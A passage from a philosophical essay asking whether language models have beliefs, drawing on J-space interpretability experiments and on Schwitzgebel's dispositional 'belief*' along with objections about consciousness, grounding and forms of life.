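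The J-space also has a role in reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to get from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" in the J-space, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked in 70% of 50 such prompts on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The researchers then made probes for the unspoken middle step without using the J-space, and split what each probe detected into parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part was usually only 10–15% of the whole, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the outside part did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they prevented the change from spreading into the J-space. Most of what a probe detects may therefore contribute very little to the reasoning that interests us.

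Suppressing the most active contents of the J-space reduced the model's score on these two-step questions to near zero. It hardly affected the model's ability to classify the mood of a text or pick the odd one out. Arithmetic performance fell less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own output.

These results are the closest anyone has come to finding Stich's division in a language model, but they have several limits:

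- The method only finds concepts that correspond to a single token. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that this is one reason why many swaps failed. When they swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across sixteen kinds of question, 76 of 192 attempts succeeded, or 101 when they made the change twice as strong.
- The method gives a list of active concepts and does not show how they fit together. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active, we still don't know whether the model represents that spiders have eight legs.
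- Gurnee and colleagues cannot yet say in advance which tasks will depend on the J-space, or what causes a concept to enter it.
- The researchers work for the company whose models they studied. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, provide an outside commentary by two neuroscientists who helped to develop the workspace theory. They say that Anthropic's report was still changing as they wrote, partly in response to their questions.

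The second limit matters most for belief, because the content of a belief is a whole proposition. Being accessible is also not enough to make something a belief. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" became active in the J-space. This did not commit the model to any claim about oranges, just as having a song in her head does not commit Maya to any claim.

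### Schwitzgebel's belief*

Some philosophers think that these details about activations matter only indirectly. On Schwitzgebel's dispositional theory, believing something means being disposed to feel as well as behave in certain ways. He calls his position "superficialism" because he thinks that nothing beneath these dispositions determines what someone believes. *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* compares belief to extraversion. Extraverts have brains that make them outgoing, but being an extravert consists in having the dispositions, not that kind of brain.

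The dispositions to feel cause trouble for machines, because we may never agree on whether they feel anything. Schwitzgebel therefore proposes a substitute that he writes "belief*", with an asterisk, which leaves out consciousness. Roughly, a language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if:

- it consistently says so, or something to the same effect, when someone asks;
- it often brings this in when it is relevant to something else;
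- it rarely denies it, claims not to know it, or denies what obviously follows from it;
- it commonly draws obvious conclusions from it and other things that it believes*, when those conclusions matter to what it is writing;
- these dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives evidence that Paris is not the capital.

Schwitzgebel's conditions are deliberately inexact, and he thinks we should apply them as strictly as our purposes require. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It said iron and gave iron the wrong atomic number, then listed the elements correctly and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He judged that models did not generally meet his conditions, although they did well with common knowledge such as the capital of France. The models he tried are now old, and Smolin and Wilder tested more capable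 ones, which gave much more coherent answers. But their experiment did not test whether a model keeps its view when a user challenges it, which his last condition requires.

Schwitzgebel expects robots to make this way of speaking hard to avoid. Suppose a nursing robot leaves a patient's pills in a drawer, and someone moves them while it is away. The robot returns to the drawer, finds it empty, and asks whether anybody has moved the pills. We would naturally explain this by saying it thought the pills were there. Schwitzgebel predicts that people will stop pronouncing the asterisk, and that "believe" will eventually mean what "believe*" means now.

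He thinks the philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko should welcome this. As Schwitzgebel presents him, Posłajko holds that the everyday concept of belief is "deep", meaning that it requires stored inner states that cause what people do. On this view, if people have no such states, our concept is misleading and needs revising, though it can still be useful and true to say that someone believes something. Schwitzgebel replies that everyday thinking about belief has both deep and superficial strands, so we can develop it in either direction. He also denies that people reveal a deep concept when they say someone acted *because* of what she believed. His example, like Child's, is a fragile glass.

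The dispute affects what counts as evidence about a model. If Posłajko is right about our present concept, we need to know whether a model has stored states of the right kind, and experiments like the one on the Eiffel Tower bear directly on that. If a superficial concept is acceptable, such experiments matter mainly because they help us predict what the model will do in untested cases. A drawback of a superficial concept is that Block's look-up machine could meet the conditions for belief*.

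### Whether belief needs consciousness

Schwitzgebel holds that a machine that believes* something but has no experiences is at best a borderline case of belief. He imagines someone who always behaves as if she found plaid dungarees hideous but secretly feels delight when she sees them. We would hesitate to say that she believes they are hideous. That seems right, but her delight conflicts with her behaviour, and a machine without experiences has no such conflict. Schwitzgebel accepts that people's intuitions about such a machine probably differ.

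He also argues that we care about beliefs partly because we care about what other people feel. A woman who asks what her friend thinks of her new boyfriend wants to know more than what the friend will say. But a nurse who asks whether the robot knows where the pills are probably wants to know only where it will go.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) takes a more generous view than Schwitzgebel's. It argues that our everyday practice of ascribing knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models gives us some reason to think they have these states, as long as we understand the states in an undemanding way and stay open to contrary evidence. It recommends more caution about consciousness. This position requires that something can have beliefs without being conscious, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks, as Smithies does, that to believe something is to be disposed to judge it consciously.

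The workspace experiments do not settle whether models have experiences, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on the question. When they suppressed part of the J-space, three Claude models described their own processing in flatter, more mechanical language. But the models also wrote more flatly about a woman opening a letter from someone she had not heard from in years. The J-space evidently helps a model write about anyone's experience, so this effect is not evidence that the model has experiences itself.

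### Contact with the world

Another objection is that a language model has only dealt with words. Maya's beliefs about the apple tree come from seeing it, and she can water it or bump into it. A model trained on text has learned which words appear with "apple tree", and a critic may say that its answers are therefore not *about* trees.

One reply is that people have beliefs about many things they know only through words. Most of what Tom believes about Confucius comes from books, which link him to Confucius through a long chain of writers. The people whose writing went into a model's training had seen trees, so a similar chain links the model to trees. The critic can answer that Tom learned words like "teacher" and "old" partly by meeting teachers and old people, and that a text-only model learned no words this way. Theories that explain content by information or causes can support either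 side, because they disagree about how direct the link has to be.

The objection is weaker against many current systems. Sonnet 4.5 can process images, and Gurnee and colleagues found that it represented a picture of a face as a face. A language agent can look up a fare, try to buy the ticket, and get back a different price. Schwitzgebel notes that if belief requires dispositions to bodily action in the world we share, robots might have beliefs but a purely text-based model never could. That requirement seems too strong, since someone completely paralysed for years still has beliefs. Its defenders could require only that a believer once had such dispositions, but would then have to explain why the past matters so much.

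### Taking part in a form of life

Wittgenstein used the phrase "form of life" for the shared activities and reactions that give our words their use. Bennett and Hacker's objection to saying that brains believe things rests on this idea, and someone could extend the objection to language models. People who believe something get annoyed when others contradict them, and feel foolish when they turn out to be wrong. A model can write "I was wrong about the fare", as a person might, but it has not missed a train or wasted any money because of the mistake.

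A defender of the view that models have beliefs can point out that people increasingly talk about what a chatbot knows or thinks, and that they do so naturally. A critic can reply that people also say a car doesn't want to start, without meaning that it has desires. If everyone eventually speaks of machines as Schwitzgebel predicts, the critic can say that the word "belief" has changed its meaning, and Schwitzgebel accepts this.

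Anyone who uses this objection against models has to say which parts of human life belief depends on. It cannot depend on making promises or feeling foolish, since a cat does neither and can still believe there is a mouse behind the fridge. It more plausibly depends on acting on a mistake and then correcting it. A model that answers one question about train fares has no chance to do this, but an agent that goes to the wrong site, finds no ticket and changes its notes has done something very like it.
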